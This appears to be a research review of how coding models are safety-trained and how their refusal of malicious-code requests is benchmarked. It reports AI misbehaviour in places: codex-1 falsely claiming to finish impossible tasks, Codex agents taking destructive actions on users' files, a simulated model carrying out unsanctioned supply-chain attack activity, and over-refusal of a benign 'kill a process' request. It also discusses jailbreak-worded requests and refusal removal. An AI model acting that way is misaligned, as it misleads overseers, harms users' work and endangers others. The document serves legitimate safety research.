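# Refusals in coding models, and whether general harm-avoidance survives their removal

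## Refusals, harm-avoidance and how coding models are made

A coding model is a language model with extra training on code or programming tasks. Programmers use coding models to complete lines, explain errors and write whole functions. A coding agent can also edit files, run commands and use other tools over many steps. Like chat assistants, coding models sometimes decline all or part of a request. These refusals come largely from safety training, which teaches a model which requests to decline and how to answer sensitive ones.

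Refusals are the most visible part of harm-avoidance. A harm-avoiding model may also notice that a plan would hurt someone, call the plan wrong, or leave a user's files intact without being told to. Most safety training consists of general conversations about topics such as drugs, weapons and hatred. It is an open question how much this training affects a model's response to a request for a working program, and how much of the rest of harm-avoidance would survive if refusals were removed.

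### From general model to coding model

Developers first pretrain a neural network on a very large body of text, teaching it to predict each token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. To make a coding model, developers continue this training on mostly code. They then use instruction tuning, which trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. Many recent systems add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward.

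Meta's Code Llama is an early and well-documented case. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) started from Llama 2, a general model trained on 2 trillion tokens, only 80 billion of them code. They trained the 7-, 13- and 34-billion-parameter versions on another 500 billion tokens, and a later 70-billion version on a trillion. The mix was 85% code, 8% discussions of code in ordinary language, and 7% general text, included to preserve the model's grasp of natural language. They then trained the models to handle long files. The final stage produced the instruction-following version, Code Llama - Instruct, and used about 5 billion more tokens at the three smaller sizes. That stage contained all of its safety data and was about a hundredth the size of the code training before it.

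Newer coding models also go through a large training stage between pretraining and instruction tuning, but their developers aim it at the work of coding agents. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a "midtraining" stage of hundreds of billions of tokens in models such as Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5 and Composer 2. Midtraining supplies records of agents at work, which are almost absent from ordinary pretraining text. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) gives a larger figure for its own model, trillions of tokens, with about 600 billion from whole code repositories. The team also produced about 800,000 software tasks that a computer can check automatically. One method was to plant a bug in working code and keep it only if existing tests failed with the bug and passed once it was removed.

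Reinforcement learning on code is practical because the tasks are checkable. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) introduces GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks in a variety of environments. OpenAI wanted the model to write code close to human style, follow instructions exactly, and rerun tests until they pass. A passing test is good evidence that a program works, but not that anyone should have written it, so anything a coding model learns about harm has to come from other data.

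### Where safety training enters

Meta had already made a chat version of Llama 2 with safety training, but Rozière and colleagues built Code Llama on the base model instead. They added safety afterwards by reusing the conversations that had trained the chat version. This data included thousands of worked demonstrations and millions of examples in which a reward model, a second network that scores answers, had picked the best of several attempts. Some of the data taught helpfulness and some taught safety, and the stated purpose was to let Code Llama "inherit" both from Llama 2.

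The inherited dataset contained few coding tasks. Human annotation of code is expensive because it requires professional developers, so Rozière and colleagues generated their coding examples by machine. They used Llama 2 to write 62,000 interview-style questions, and about 52,000 remained after they removed duplicates. Code Llama then generated tests and solutions, and produced a solution that passed its tests for roughly 14,000 of the questions. The training data for programming and for safety therefore came from largely separate sources, overlapping in some added prompts about risks specific to code.

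On standard prose tests, which don't include requests for programs, the inheritance was uneven. For the 34-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning cut the share of toxic outputs from 17.62% to zero, almost exactly matching Llama 2's chat version. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 34.64% to 47.37%, still well below the 67.20% for the chat version of the same size. Part of that gap existed before instruction tuning, because the code-trained base model scored lower than the plain Llama 2 model, which scored 43.45%.

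Meta examined code directly in three rounds of red teaming, in which 25 employees, including specialists in malware and offensive security, tried to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers then took prompts that the red teamers had written to elicit malicious code and scored the answers with Llama 2's safety reward model. Code Llama's answers tended to score as safer than those of ChatGPT, then GPT-3.5 Turbo. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the scorer was itself a product of Llama 2's chat safety work, so the comparison assumes some of the carry-over that one would want to test. Rozière and colleagues also reported that longer training on their instruction data, which prioritised safety, tended to degrade coding performance.

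GPT-5-Codex, a later model, has two layers of safety data. The first is the existing ChatGPT data on refusing harmful tasks, such as requests for guidance on making illegal drugs. According to OpenAI, this data already leads the model to refuse related coding tasks, such as building a website that sells those drugs. The second layer concerns malware. For codex-1, the predecessor of GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI wrote a more detailed policy and generated synthetic prompts, code snippets and computing environments around malware scenarios. The training distinguished requests the model should refuse outright from those it should answer with only contextual or defensive information. It also covered dual-use requests, which serve defenders and attackers alike. OpenAI wanted the model to avoid refusing these too often, because legitimate work deep inside an operating system can resemble malware development.

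Developers order the training stages differently. Code Llama was trained on safety data in its last stage. The Qwen Team includes safety data in the fine-tuning that follows midtraining, then trains several specialised expert models from the resulting model and merges their abilities into one model. Safety behaviour learned in that fine-tuning therefore has to persist through further rounds of training.

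### Four parts of harm-avoidance

Harm-avoidance has four parts that a tester can examine separately. All four appear in the case of an employee who is thinking of forging a doctor's note to get a day off.

- Recognising harm is identifying that an act would hurt or wrong somebody. Shown the employee's plan, the model points out that the note would deceive the employer.
- Declining to help is refusal. Asked to write the note, the model does not write it.
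- Judging conduct as wrong is giving a moral verdict. Asked whether forging the note would be acceptable, the model answers that it would not.
- Not doing harm unasked concerns the model's own conduct during innocent work. Asked for an honest email requesting the day off, the model does not slip in an invented illness.

Recognition and judgement are closely related, but a model could correctly state that the note would deceive the employer and still call it acceptable. It could also condemn forgery in general and then write the note on request. A high score on one part is therefore weak evidence of high scores on the others.

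Code Llama's red teaming found limited evidence of over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests. For example, the model declined to answer a question about how to "kill" a process, the ordinary term for stopping a running program. It also refused openly malicious requests but complied with a dual-use request whose wording mentioned no harmful purpose. That compliance could be a failure to recognise harm, or it could equally be the right response because the code had benign uses, and a count of refusals cannot distinguish between the two.

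The fourth part involves neither a harmful request nor a refusal, and it matters most for coding agents because they act on real files. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clean a folder and loses data as a result. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made while the models were working. It therefore included a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits in GPT-5.3-Codex's safety training, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place.

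Evaluators outside the companies also test separately for harm that models do without being asked. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### Refusal removal in hosted and open-weight models

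Refusal removal is any change, by whatever method, that makes a model answer requests it used to decline. The definition doesn't cover the other three parts of harm-avoidance. The model might still recognise harm, condemn it and take care with a user's files, or it might have lost some of that too.

How much protection is lost when a model's refusals are removed depends on who runs the model. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, where the provider can add other defences that may catch a harmful request if the model wrongly complies. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes the defences around codex-1. The agent worked in an isolated container with no access to the internet or the user's computer. One monitor looked for attempts to obtain malware and another flagged tasks that broke OpenAI's policies, in addition to a company-wide programme for detecting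 abuse. With GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI let users enable internet access for individual projects and approve commands outside the sandbox, but it kept monitoring for harmful use.

Anyone can download and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Code Llama or Qwen3-Coder-Next. When someone runs a copy on their own machine, no provider sees the prompts, and there is no sandbox unless that person sets one up. The model's safety training is the only one of these protections that comes with the download, and the same person can change it.

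That freedom is also the main attraction of open weights. *SERA* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, argues that open-weight coding agents should have a basic advantage in many applications because an organisation can specialise them to its private codebase. It reports training a 32-billion-parameter agent for about $2,000 of computing. Such cheap retraining is useful to ordinary software teams, and a rule against altering open-weight models would remove much of the reason for releasing them.

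The stakes rise as the models become more capable. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 successes out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute adds that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public deployment. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes two more limits: no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

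The test shows how much can depend on safeguards once a model has the skill. It cannot show how an open-weight model would behave without refusals, because it measured capability and both Astra models belong to OpenAI. In 2025 the AI Security Institute put open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber tasks. A later evaluation found narrower gaps, though the institute cautions that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

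### Three separate questions

Discussions of coding models and safety often run three questions together, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The cleanest test of whether chat safety training carries over to code would compare models that differ only in whether their safety data included code. Company documents offer less controlled evidence. OpenAI found that its chat data already produced some refusals of coding tasks, but it still judged that malware needed its own policy and data.

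Testing whether refusals are weaker for code requires matched requests that involve the same harm and differ only in form. A security-knowledge request is for a prose explanation of a harmful technique, while a malicious-code request is for a working program or program change that would do harm. Chat training could carry over to code substantially and still leave refusals weaker there. A gap could also have causes other than the training data. For example, it may be hard to tell from a programming task what the result is for.

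The question here is whether removing a model's refusals also changes the three other parts of its harm-avoidance, so the comparison is between the same model before and after removal. The answers to the other two questions do not settle this one, because a model whose code refusals were weak from the start might still have sound moral judgement, and one with strong refusals might have little other harm-avoidance.

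## How refusal of malicious code is measured, and what coding models score

A refusal test needs a collection of harmful requests, a model to answer them, and a judge to decide whether each answer counts as a refusal. The judge may be a person, another language model or an automatic check. The refusal rate is the share of requests the model declined. The same model can get very different refusal rates from two tests if their requests or judges differ, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which requests and judge were used.

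### Refusal tests and flaw tests

Researchers use the term "code security" for two kinds of test. In a refusal test, they ask for a malicious program, as a user who wants to do harm might, and record whether the model declines. In a flaw test, they set ordinary programming tasks and check whether the model accidentally gives honest users code that an attacker could exploit. Young and Moody (2026) note in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* that surveys of the field often confuse the two.

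*Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*, a vendor's report from 2026, tested the code that models write for security flaws. Coding models had an average security pass rate of 51% and general models 52%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. These numbers don't measure refusal, because a model that often writes insecure code for honest users might still refuse every request for ransomware. They are closer to measuring whether a model avoids harm that nobody asked for, although an accidental bug usually reflects a lack of skill.

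### Requests for programs and requests for explanations

Young and Moody also divide refusal tests by the form of answer the user wants. They classify a request for a working keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types, as a malicious-code request, and a question about how keyloggers work and how criminals use them as a security-knowledge request. The user's choice of verb does not affect the label. A request to "develop" a plan for stealing data counts as a security-knowledge request because the answer would be prose.

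Young and Moody (2026) argue in *Code as a Weapon* that coding models should meet a higher standard of refusal than chat assistants, because anyone can run a finished program at once, while the reader of an explanation still has to build the tool. However, a detailed explanation of a previously unknown flaw in widely used software could do more harm than a crude virus that every antivirus program detects.

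Their other argument is about measurement, and it holds whichever kind of answer is more dangerous. If a model treats requests for explanations differently from requests for malware, a single refusal rate over both will hide the difference. Young and Moody (2026) also give a practical reason to separate them in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*. Defenders depend on open discussion of attack techniques, they point out, so a model that refused explanations as firmly as malware would hinder security teaching and research.

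### Why published refusal rates are hard to compare

Young and Moody's review covers thirteen public collections of requests, from AdvBench in July 2023 to JAWS-Bench in October 2025. Each collection had to test whether coding models or coding agents refuse to produce malicious software. They left out tests about flaws in code, multiple-choice tests of security knowledge, and general safety tests with too little coding in them. They searched five databases in May 2026 and followed up references in the collections they found. They added one more, ASTRA, after its lead author wrote to them.

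The collections range from about 100 requests to 12,662. Most consist of single requests for code, but MOCHA spreads some requests over several turns of conversation, and JAWS-Bench gives agents partly written projects. Some collections state the harmful aim openly, and others include wording intended to defeat safety training. The requests in Scam2Prompt look like ordinary questions from developers and never state a harmful aim.

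Reported refusal rates vary just as much. Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *RMCBench*, reported that eleven models refused 28.71% of requests on average. Young and Moody give an average of 60.93% across 29 models for the plain requests in MalwareBench (2025), and rates from 2.5% to 49.0% for the open-source models in MOCHA (2025). The first two figures come from different requests, models and judges, so they don't show that models became twice as likely to refuse between 2024 and 2025.

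Scoring adds further uncertainty because none of the thirteen collections included a standard measure of agreement between independent raters on the refusal labels. Some papers relied on their authors' own judgement, and others used automatic detectors or scripts that checked what the code did. MalwareBench went further than most by having three annotators label 300 answers. GPT-4o's labels matched theirs about 80% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini's about 67%. Errors on that scale could easily hide a difference of a few points between two models.

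The score also depends on whether the judge counts willingness as compliance or requires a working program. In the part of JAWS-Bench that uses only written requests, agents went along with 61% of requests on average, but only 27% of requests led to code that ran from start to finish.

### How the mix of requests changes the score

The proportion of code requests in a collection can change a model's score even if the model behaves in exactly the same way. Imagine a model that refuses 95% of knowledge requests and 50% of code requests. Its overall refusal rate is a weighted average:

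R = wC + (1 − w)K

Here w is the share of code requests in the collection, C is the refusal rate on code requests, and K is the refusal rate on knowledge requests. On a collection that is 99% code, the model scores 0.99 × 0.50 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.5045, or about 50%. On a collection that is 30% code, it scores 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.815, or about 82%.

Testers cannot calculate C and K from the overall score alone. A different model that refused 82% of code requests and 82% of knowledge requests would get the same score on the 30% collection, although it would produce far less malware. To tell the two models apart, testers have to label each request and report C and K separately.

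### A labelled bank of 6,675 requests

Young and Moody pooled requests from eight of the thirteen collections, using filtered subsets of CySecBench and MalwareBench, and labelled each request as code or knowledge. The table shows how much the mix of the two varies between collections, and its last column gives the score the imaginary model would get on each.

| Collection | Requests in the bank | Labelled as code | Share of code | Imaginary model's refusal rate |
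|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMCBench | 473 | 473 | 100% | 50% |
| MalwareBench | 320 | 320 | 100% | 50% |
| RedCode | 160 | 160 | 100% | 50% |
| ASTRA | 1,995 | 1,993 | 99.9% | 50% |
| Scam2Prompt | 1,377 | 971 | 70.5% | 63% |
| JailbreakBench | 10 | 6 | 60% | 68% |
| CySecBench | 1,820 | 702 | 38.6% | 78% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 123 | 23.7% | 84% |

Five language models served as judges: Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1. Each received the same definitions and eight worked examples, and a label needed at least three votes. The panel labelled 4,748 requests as code and 1,923 as knowledge, and reached no majority on four. The judges sorted the requests but did not answer them, so the bank contains no refusal rates.

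Young and Moody measured the judges' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for three or more raters that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, averaged over all requests. Five judges form ten pairs, and the agreement on one request is the share of those pairs that chose the same label. A unanimous vote gives 1, a four-to-one vote gives 0.6 and a three-to-two vote gives 0.4. Pₑ is the agreement expected if the judges had voted at random with the same overall proportions of code and knowledge votes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

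For the 6,552 requests that all five judges labelled, Young and Moody report an observed agreement of 0.904 and a kappa of 0.767, which is "substantial" on a widely used scale (0.61 to 0.80). Those figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.59, the level expected if about 71% of the votes were for code (0.71² + 0.29² ≈ 0.59). The judges were unanimous on 77% of all requests. Among the collections with a real mix of labels, they agreed least on CySecBench, with a kappa of 0.664. Many of its requests use words such as "design", which could call for either a program or a description.

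Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so it is unreliable when nearly every item has the same label. On RMCBench the judges' observed agreement was 0.975, but kappa was −0.012 because almost every vote was for code, which put chance agreement at about 0.975 too. For collections like this one, Young and Moody recommend reporting observed agreement alongside kappa.

### What happened when the judges changed

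An earlier version of the bank covered 3,133 requests from four of the collections. For that version, Young and Moody used a different panel of two coding models (Qwen3-Coder-Next and GPT-5.3-Codex) and three general ones (GLM-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6). Its kappa was 0.876. The later panel relabelled the same requests and matched the earlier panel's verdict on 2,959 of them (94.45%).

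Of the 174 mismatches, only 72 were requests that switched from one label to the other. The later paper lists another 98 as requests on which the earlier panel had reached no majority, although the original paper had counted none as undecided. Where both panels reached a decision, Cohen's kappa, a similar statistic for two raters, was 0.952.

Four of the five judges changed, although Young and Moody describe this as a complete replacement. Qwen3-Coder-Next appears in both of their lists, and one of the new judges, GLM-5.1, is the successor to GLM-5. The two panels' labels still largely agreed. However, both panels used identical instructions and examples, so the result mainly shows that language models can apply this definition consistently. Young and Moody did not compare the labels with human ones. The labels also don't indicate how harmful a request is or whether a model should refuse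 it.

### RMCBench: text inputs and code inputs

RMCBench compares two forms of request for malicious code. In 282 of its 473 requests, the user describes the desired program in words. In the other 191, the user supplies malicious code and asks the model to complete it or translate it into another programming language. Because all the requests ask for code, the benchmark does not compare code requests with knowledge requests.

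Chen and colleagues based the requests on 392 malware-related repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They tested nine general models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and two coding models, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. They checked 269 of its judgments by hand. GPT-4 correctly labelled all 60 refusals in that sample but wrongly counted five other answers as refusals, so the published refusal rates may be slightly high.

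The models refused 40.36% of requests on average when the input was text and 11.52% when it was code. Among the code inputs, they refused 15.36% of completion tasks and 7.29% of translation tasks. The overall figure of 28.71% is a weighted average of the text and code rates, so it depends on the mix of inputs. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

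The comparison between inputs is also less clean than the two averages suggest, because the text requests were themselves a mixture:

- Eighty requests named the malware or attack outright, and the models refused 60.80% of them.
- Another 102 described what the program would do without using such terms, and the models refused 28.43%.
- The remaining 100 included wording designed to defeat safety training, and the models refused 36.18%.

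Refusal rates differed by about 32 points between inputs that named the attack and inputs that only described it, slightly more than the 29-point difference between text and code inputs. Models might refuse code less often partly because they have to work out its purpose. Chen and colleagues also found that models refused less often as inputs grew longer, and code inputs tend to be long.

By contrast, agents tested on RedCode, a 2024 benchmark for coding agents, rejected risky instructions less often in ordinary language than in code, according to Young and Moody's summary. RedCode also tests agents that run code, so the two designs are not equivalent, but together their results are evidence against a general rule that code inputs weaken refusals.

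In RMCBench, the general model Llama 2 13B refused 48.84% of all requests, while Code Llama, a coding model of the same size, refused 30.66%. The gap was smaller when a text request named the attack, with Llama 2 refusing 88.75% and Code Llama 78.75%. When a request only described what the program would do, Llama 2 refused 69.61% and Code Llama only 18.63%. Much of Code Llama's safety data came from Llama 2's chat version, so refusal of openly malicious terms seems to have carried over much better here than refusal of descriptions of the same kind of program.

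Comparing one pair of models cannot establish that specialising in code caused the drop, because Code Llama's instruction tuning also differed from Llama 2's. Coding models also don't always refuse less than general ones. The other coding model tested, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, refused 44.19% of requests, the second-highest rate among the eleven models and higher than GPT-4's 35.73%.

### "Code Red!": three coding models among seventy

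A year later, *Code Red!* (Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, testing 70 models on 509 handwritten requests related to software. The requests covered malware, copyright violations, and unfair or dangerous uses such as biased code. The team discarded vague and dual-use requests so that nearly every request would be clearly harmful. They also excluded models that cost more than $1.60 per million tokens, including some of the strongest at the time.

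The researchers sorted answers into four groups: refusals, harmless replies, harmful answers with a warning, and harmful answers without one. Three of them labelled 1,000 answers and agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to Fleiss' kappa) of 0.95. The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels to sort the remaining answers. It agreed less closely with the human labels, with a kappa of about 0.82.

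Only three of the 70 models specialised in code. Al-Kaswan and colleagues ranked the models by their share of harmful answers without a warning, lowest first. DeepSeek Coder came 20th, Google's PaLM 2 Codechat came 49th and Mistral's Codestral Mamba came 62nd. The team concluded that coding models did not stand out from the others.

Comparisons between models from the same company are also mixed. DeepSeek Coder ranked two places below DeepSeek's general chat model, but PaLM 2 Codechat ranked 21 places above the matching general version of PaLM 2, which came last. The study included too few coding models to detect a moderate disadvantage, though its results rule out a large and universal one among the models tested. It also doesn't report separate results for code and knowledge requests, so a model that did much worse on code requests could still have ranked in the middle.

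*Code Red!* and RMCBench also count refusals differently. In *Code Red!*, Google's Gemma 2 models rarely refused outright, but they had the lowest shares of harmful answers because they usually gave a harmless reply instead. In RMCBench, a reply that withheld the malicious code and offered safe advice would have counted as a refusal. The same behaviour could therefore produce a low refusal rate in *Code Red!* and a high one in RMCBench.

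Responses also varied by type of harm. Models most often responded to malware requests with refusals or warnings, and to copyright requests with harmless replies. Larger models tended to give fewer harmful answers, but the correlation was weak (−0.27).

### Results from 2026

Newer commercial models refuse direct malicious requests much more often. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (2026) reports that the current models it tested refused nearly all harmful requests made directly in chat, including those from *Code Red!*, so the 2024 averages are a poor guide to how current commercial models respond to openly malicious requests.

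Refusal rates can differ considerably among smaller open-weight models. *Willing but Unable* (2026) includes a test of whether unmodified coding models from a single family refuse when a user asks for code with a deliberate flaw in how it handles database queries. The 14-billion-parameter model refused all 70 requests in each of three runs. The 3-billion model refused none of the requests from one collection and 6.7% of those from another. A 7-billion version refused 4.7% of the requests in the second collection.

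The paper suggests that smaller models may receive less safety training, but adds that results from one family can't establish this. Refusal rates vary by size within that family, so an average refusal rate for "coding models" depends heavily on which sizes the testers choose, as well as on the mix of requests.

### The gap within thirteen coding models

The most direct comparison of refusals for code and knowledge requests comes from a review by Young and Moody, but it is also the least documented. They report that thirteen coding models refused nearly all knowledge requests but refused code requests much less often. The gap between the two refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Because the gap is measured within each model, differences in size or general ability between models cannot explain it.

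The figures come from a companion study by the same researchers, which Young and Moody listed as a manuscript in preparation in May 2026. Searches in December 2026 found no published version. The review does not name the thirteen models, give their individual refusal rates or explain how the companion study scored the answers. Read literally, the sentence reporting the gap means that the models complied with code requests at lower rates, but the rest of the passage makes sense only if they refused at lower rates.

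The range is best treated as preliminary. It fits the idea that a coding model can reliably refuse harmful questions and still write harmful programs, but nobody outside the project can yet check how large the effect is or how many models lie near each end.

### What else could produce the gap

Weaker safety training for code could explain the gap, but so could differences in subject between the two sets of requests. The earlier bank, which Young and Moody built partly for the companion study, does not pair requests that involve the same harm, although they call the sets matched. Its 388 knowledge requests all come from AdvBench and include subjects such as terrorism and insider trading. Its 1,554 code requests come from four collections, most of them devoted to malware and cyberattacks. A model that refused terrorism questions more firmly than hacking questions would show a gap even if it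 treated prose and code the same way.

The sets also differ in how openly they state the harm. The code set includes all 473 requests from RMCBench, of which 100 are worded to defeat safety training and 191 supply existing malicious code. Together, these two groups make up nearly a fifth of the code set, and the knowledge set has no equivalent. If the companion study used the whole bank, part of the gap could come from comparing plain questions with requests deliberately written to be hard to refuse.

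AdvBench may also be unusually easy to recognise. It has been public since 2023, safety researchers use it widely, and when it came out, models with safety training already refused its plain requests almost every time. Developers may since have trained their models on it or on similar requests. During the labelling of the larger bank, the company hosting one of the judges, GPT-OSS-120B, ran a content filter that happened to block 115 of the 520 AdvBench requests but only eight of the other 6,155. The filter is not a coding model, and AdvBench also contains some code requests, but the pattern suggests that AdvBench's requests are more obviously harmful than most.

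Some ambiguous code requests may deserve an answer. A program that sends heavy traffic to a server could be part of an attack, or it could test whether the owner's site can handle a busy day. A lower refusal rate on such requests may therefore reflect reasonable judgement.

These differences could explain why a gap exists, but if all thirteen models received the same requests, the requests alone cannot explain why the gap is 4.5 points in one model and 71.8 in another. The models must differ in how they respond to code, to unclear wording or to the particular subjects in each set. The published figures do not show which of these matters most.

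Existing data would allow a fairer test. The earlier bank contains 129 code requests from AdvBench, which researchers could compare with the 388 knowledge requests from the same source. The larger bank has 702 code requests and 1,118 knowledge requests from CySecBench, all about cybersecurity, but the judges found the two types hardest to tell apart in this collection. The strongest design would still use requests written as matched pairs, with both requests in each pair stating the harm equally openly.

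## How far chat safety training carries over to commercial coding models

OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models before release and publish results in documents called system cards. Several cards list scores for a coding model next to scores for a general model from the same family, which few public benchmarks do. The weakness of system cards is that each company writes the tests, runs them and decides which results to publish.

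Chat safety training can carry over in two ways. It can persist, so that the model still answers harmful questions safely after its extra training on code. It can also transfer, so that the model declines harmful programming tasks that the chat data never covered. If safety persisted without transferring, the model would refuse to explain how to make an illegal drug but would still write ransomware.

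### Malware refusals

When OpenAI released codex-1 in May 2025, it credited the model's refusal to build a website for selling illegal drugs to its chat data. That data covered illegal drugs, so the model only had to extend its refusals on that subject to a coding task. Malware is a harder case because the harm lies in what the program does, and OpenAI added separate training data for it.

OpenAI repeated its statement about the chat data word for word for GPT-5-Codex that September. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) said only that the chat data were "intended to lead to refusals" of related coding tasks. OpenAI did not explain why it now described an aim instead of a result, and the change may be ordinary editing.

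None of the three cards reports how often a model refused malware requests when its only safety training came from the chat data. OpenAI did publish a before-and-after comparison for a different problem. Early versions of codex-1 often claimed to have finished impossible tasks, such as editing code that did not exist. According to OpenAI, with new training the agent correctly said it could not complete the task in 85% of test cases, up from 15%.

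The only malware scores are from after the training. codex-1 refused 97% of requests in a large synthetic benchmark and 98% in a "golden set" of test cases that OpenAI's policy experts put together. GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused every request in the golden set, but their cards give no score for the synthetic benchmark.

OpenAI does not state how many cases the golden set contains. If there were 50, the improvement from 0.98 to 1 would amount to a single request. At 95% confidence, a perfect score on n independent cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3/n, which is 6% for 50 cases and 3% for 100. People inside OpenAI wrote both the policy and the test, so a perfect score is better evidence that the model learned OpenAI's idea of a malware request than that it would refuse requests OpenAI had not anticipated.

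A higher refusal rate also counts as better on both tests, so a model that refused every request would get full marks. The synthetic benchmark included ambiguous and dual-use requests, some of which may deserve an answer, so its 97% could include some over-refusal.

### GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5-thinking

There is more evidence on whether chat safety training persists in coding models. OpenAI does not intend its Codex models for general chat, but it still tests them on harmful conversations. For codex-1, it used an older set of tests covering 13 categories. The model matched o3, the general model it came from, in seven categories and scored at most 0.04 lower in the other six. Both models had perfect scores on violent and non-violent illicit behaviour, so the tests could not distinguish the models there.

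By the time of GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI had moved to testing models on harder conversations modelled on real use. The main measure is the share of answers that contain no content forbidden by OpenAI's policies, so both refusals and safe, helpful replies count as successes. The table compares GPT-5-Codex with GPT-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering.

| Category | GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5-thinking | Difference |
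|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 0.858 | 0.790 | +0.068 |
| Personal data | 0.922 | 0.877 | +0.045 |
| Non-violent hate | 0.926 | 0.883 | +0.043 |
| Threatening hate | 0.859 | 0.822 | +0.037 |
| Sexual exploitation | 0.958 | 0.931 | +0.027 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.935 | 0.912 | +0.023 |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 0.958 | 0.950 | +0.008 |
| Extremism | 0.946 | 0.954 | −0.008 |
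| Sexual content involving minors | 0.945 | 0.958 | −0.013 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.719 | 0.755 | −0.036 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.919 | 0.955 | −0.036 |

The coding model scored higher in seven categories and lower in four, with an average difference of +0.014. OpenAI attributed the lower scores to natural noise in the evaluation. However, noise that can lower a score by 0.036 can also raise one by that much. Three of the seven gains are smaller than 0.036, and a fourth is only slightly larger.

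How much noise to expect depends on the number of conversations in each category, which OpenAI does not give. If two models have the same true score p, and each answers n separate conversations, the typical chance difference between their measured scores is

√(2p(1 − p) / n)

If both models have a true score of 0.9 and are tested on independent sets of conversations, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 0.042 with 100 conversations each and 0.013 with 1,000. A drop of 0.036 could therefore easily be chance with 100 conversations, but would be hard to attribute to chance with 1,000. The standard error would usually be lower if both models answered the same conversations, as they probably did.

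Some later scores suggest that the sets can be small. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the extremism scores below 1 are 0.925, 0.962 and 0.981. Four, two and one failures among 53 conversations would produce those scores.

The choice of conversations could also favour the coding model. OpenAI built these benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly. A model that fails on slightly different conversations will tend to look better on them, even if it is no safer overall. The effect would be largest for the models whose failures OpenAI used, and the cards do not name them.

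OpenAI also wrote that GPT-5-Codex did better than o3 on all of these tests, but in its table GPT-5-Codex scored lower on sexual content involving minors (0.945, against 0.957 for o3). On a separate test of harmful requests worded to get round refusals, GPT-5-Codex scored within 0.006 of GPT-5-thinking in all four groups.

GPT-5 seems to have stayed about as safe in conversation after being specialised for code. The original safety training may have survived the training on code, or OpenAI may have repeated some of it while making the coding model. The published scores would look the same either way, but only survival of the original training would be persistence in the strict sense.

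### Later Codex models

OpenAI ran similar comparisons for the next two models. The categories changed somewhat between cards, and the table of scores for GPT-5.2-Codex compares it with another coding model.

| Coding model | Compared with | Higher | Equal | Lower | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| codex-1 | o3 | 0 | 7 | 6 | −0.040 |
| GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5-thinking | 7 | 0 | 4 | −0.036 |
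| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.1-thinking | 10 | 2 | 1 | −0.165 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 3 | 1 | 8 | −0.064 |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored higher than the general model, GPT-5.1-thinking, in almost every category. The exception was conversations about mental health, where it scored 0.519 to the general model's 0.684. A coding model could plausibly be weaker here, since programming work rarely involves a user in distress, but the measurement was unstable. A month later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reported a mental health score of 0.597 for the same coding model. Its score for emotional reliance, another category concerned with vulnerable users, fell from 0.917 to 0.826. Both changes are larger than any difference between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5-thinking.

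GPT-5.2-Codex, released in December 2025, scored lower than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in eight of twelve categories. Most of the drops were small. The extremism score, for example, fell from 1.000 to 0.989, equivalent to one failure in about 90 conversations. The score on requests worded to get around refusals fell from 0.967 to 0.933. OpenAI called this acceptable because it did not expect anyone to use the model as a chat assistant.

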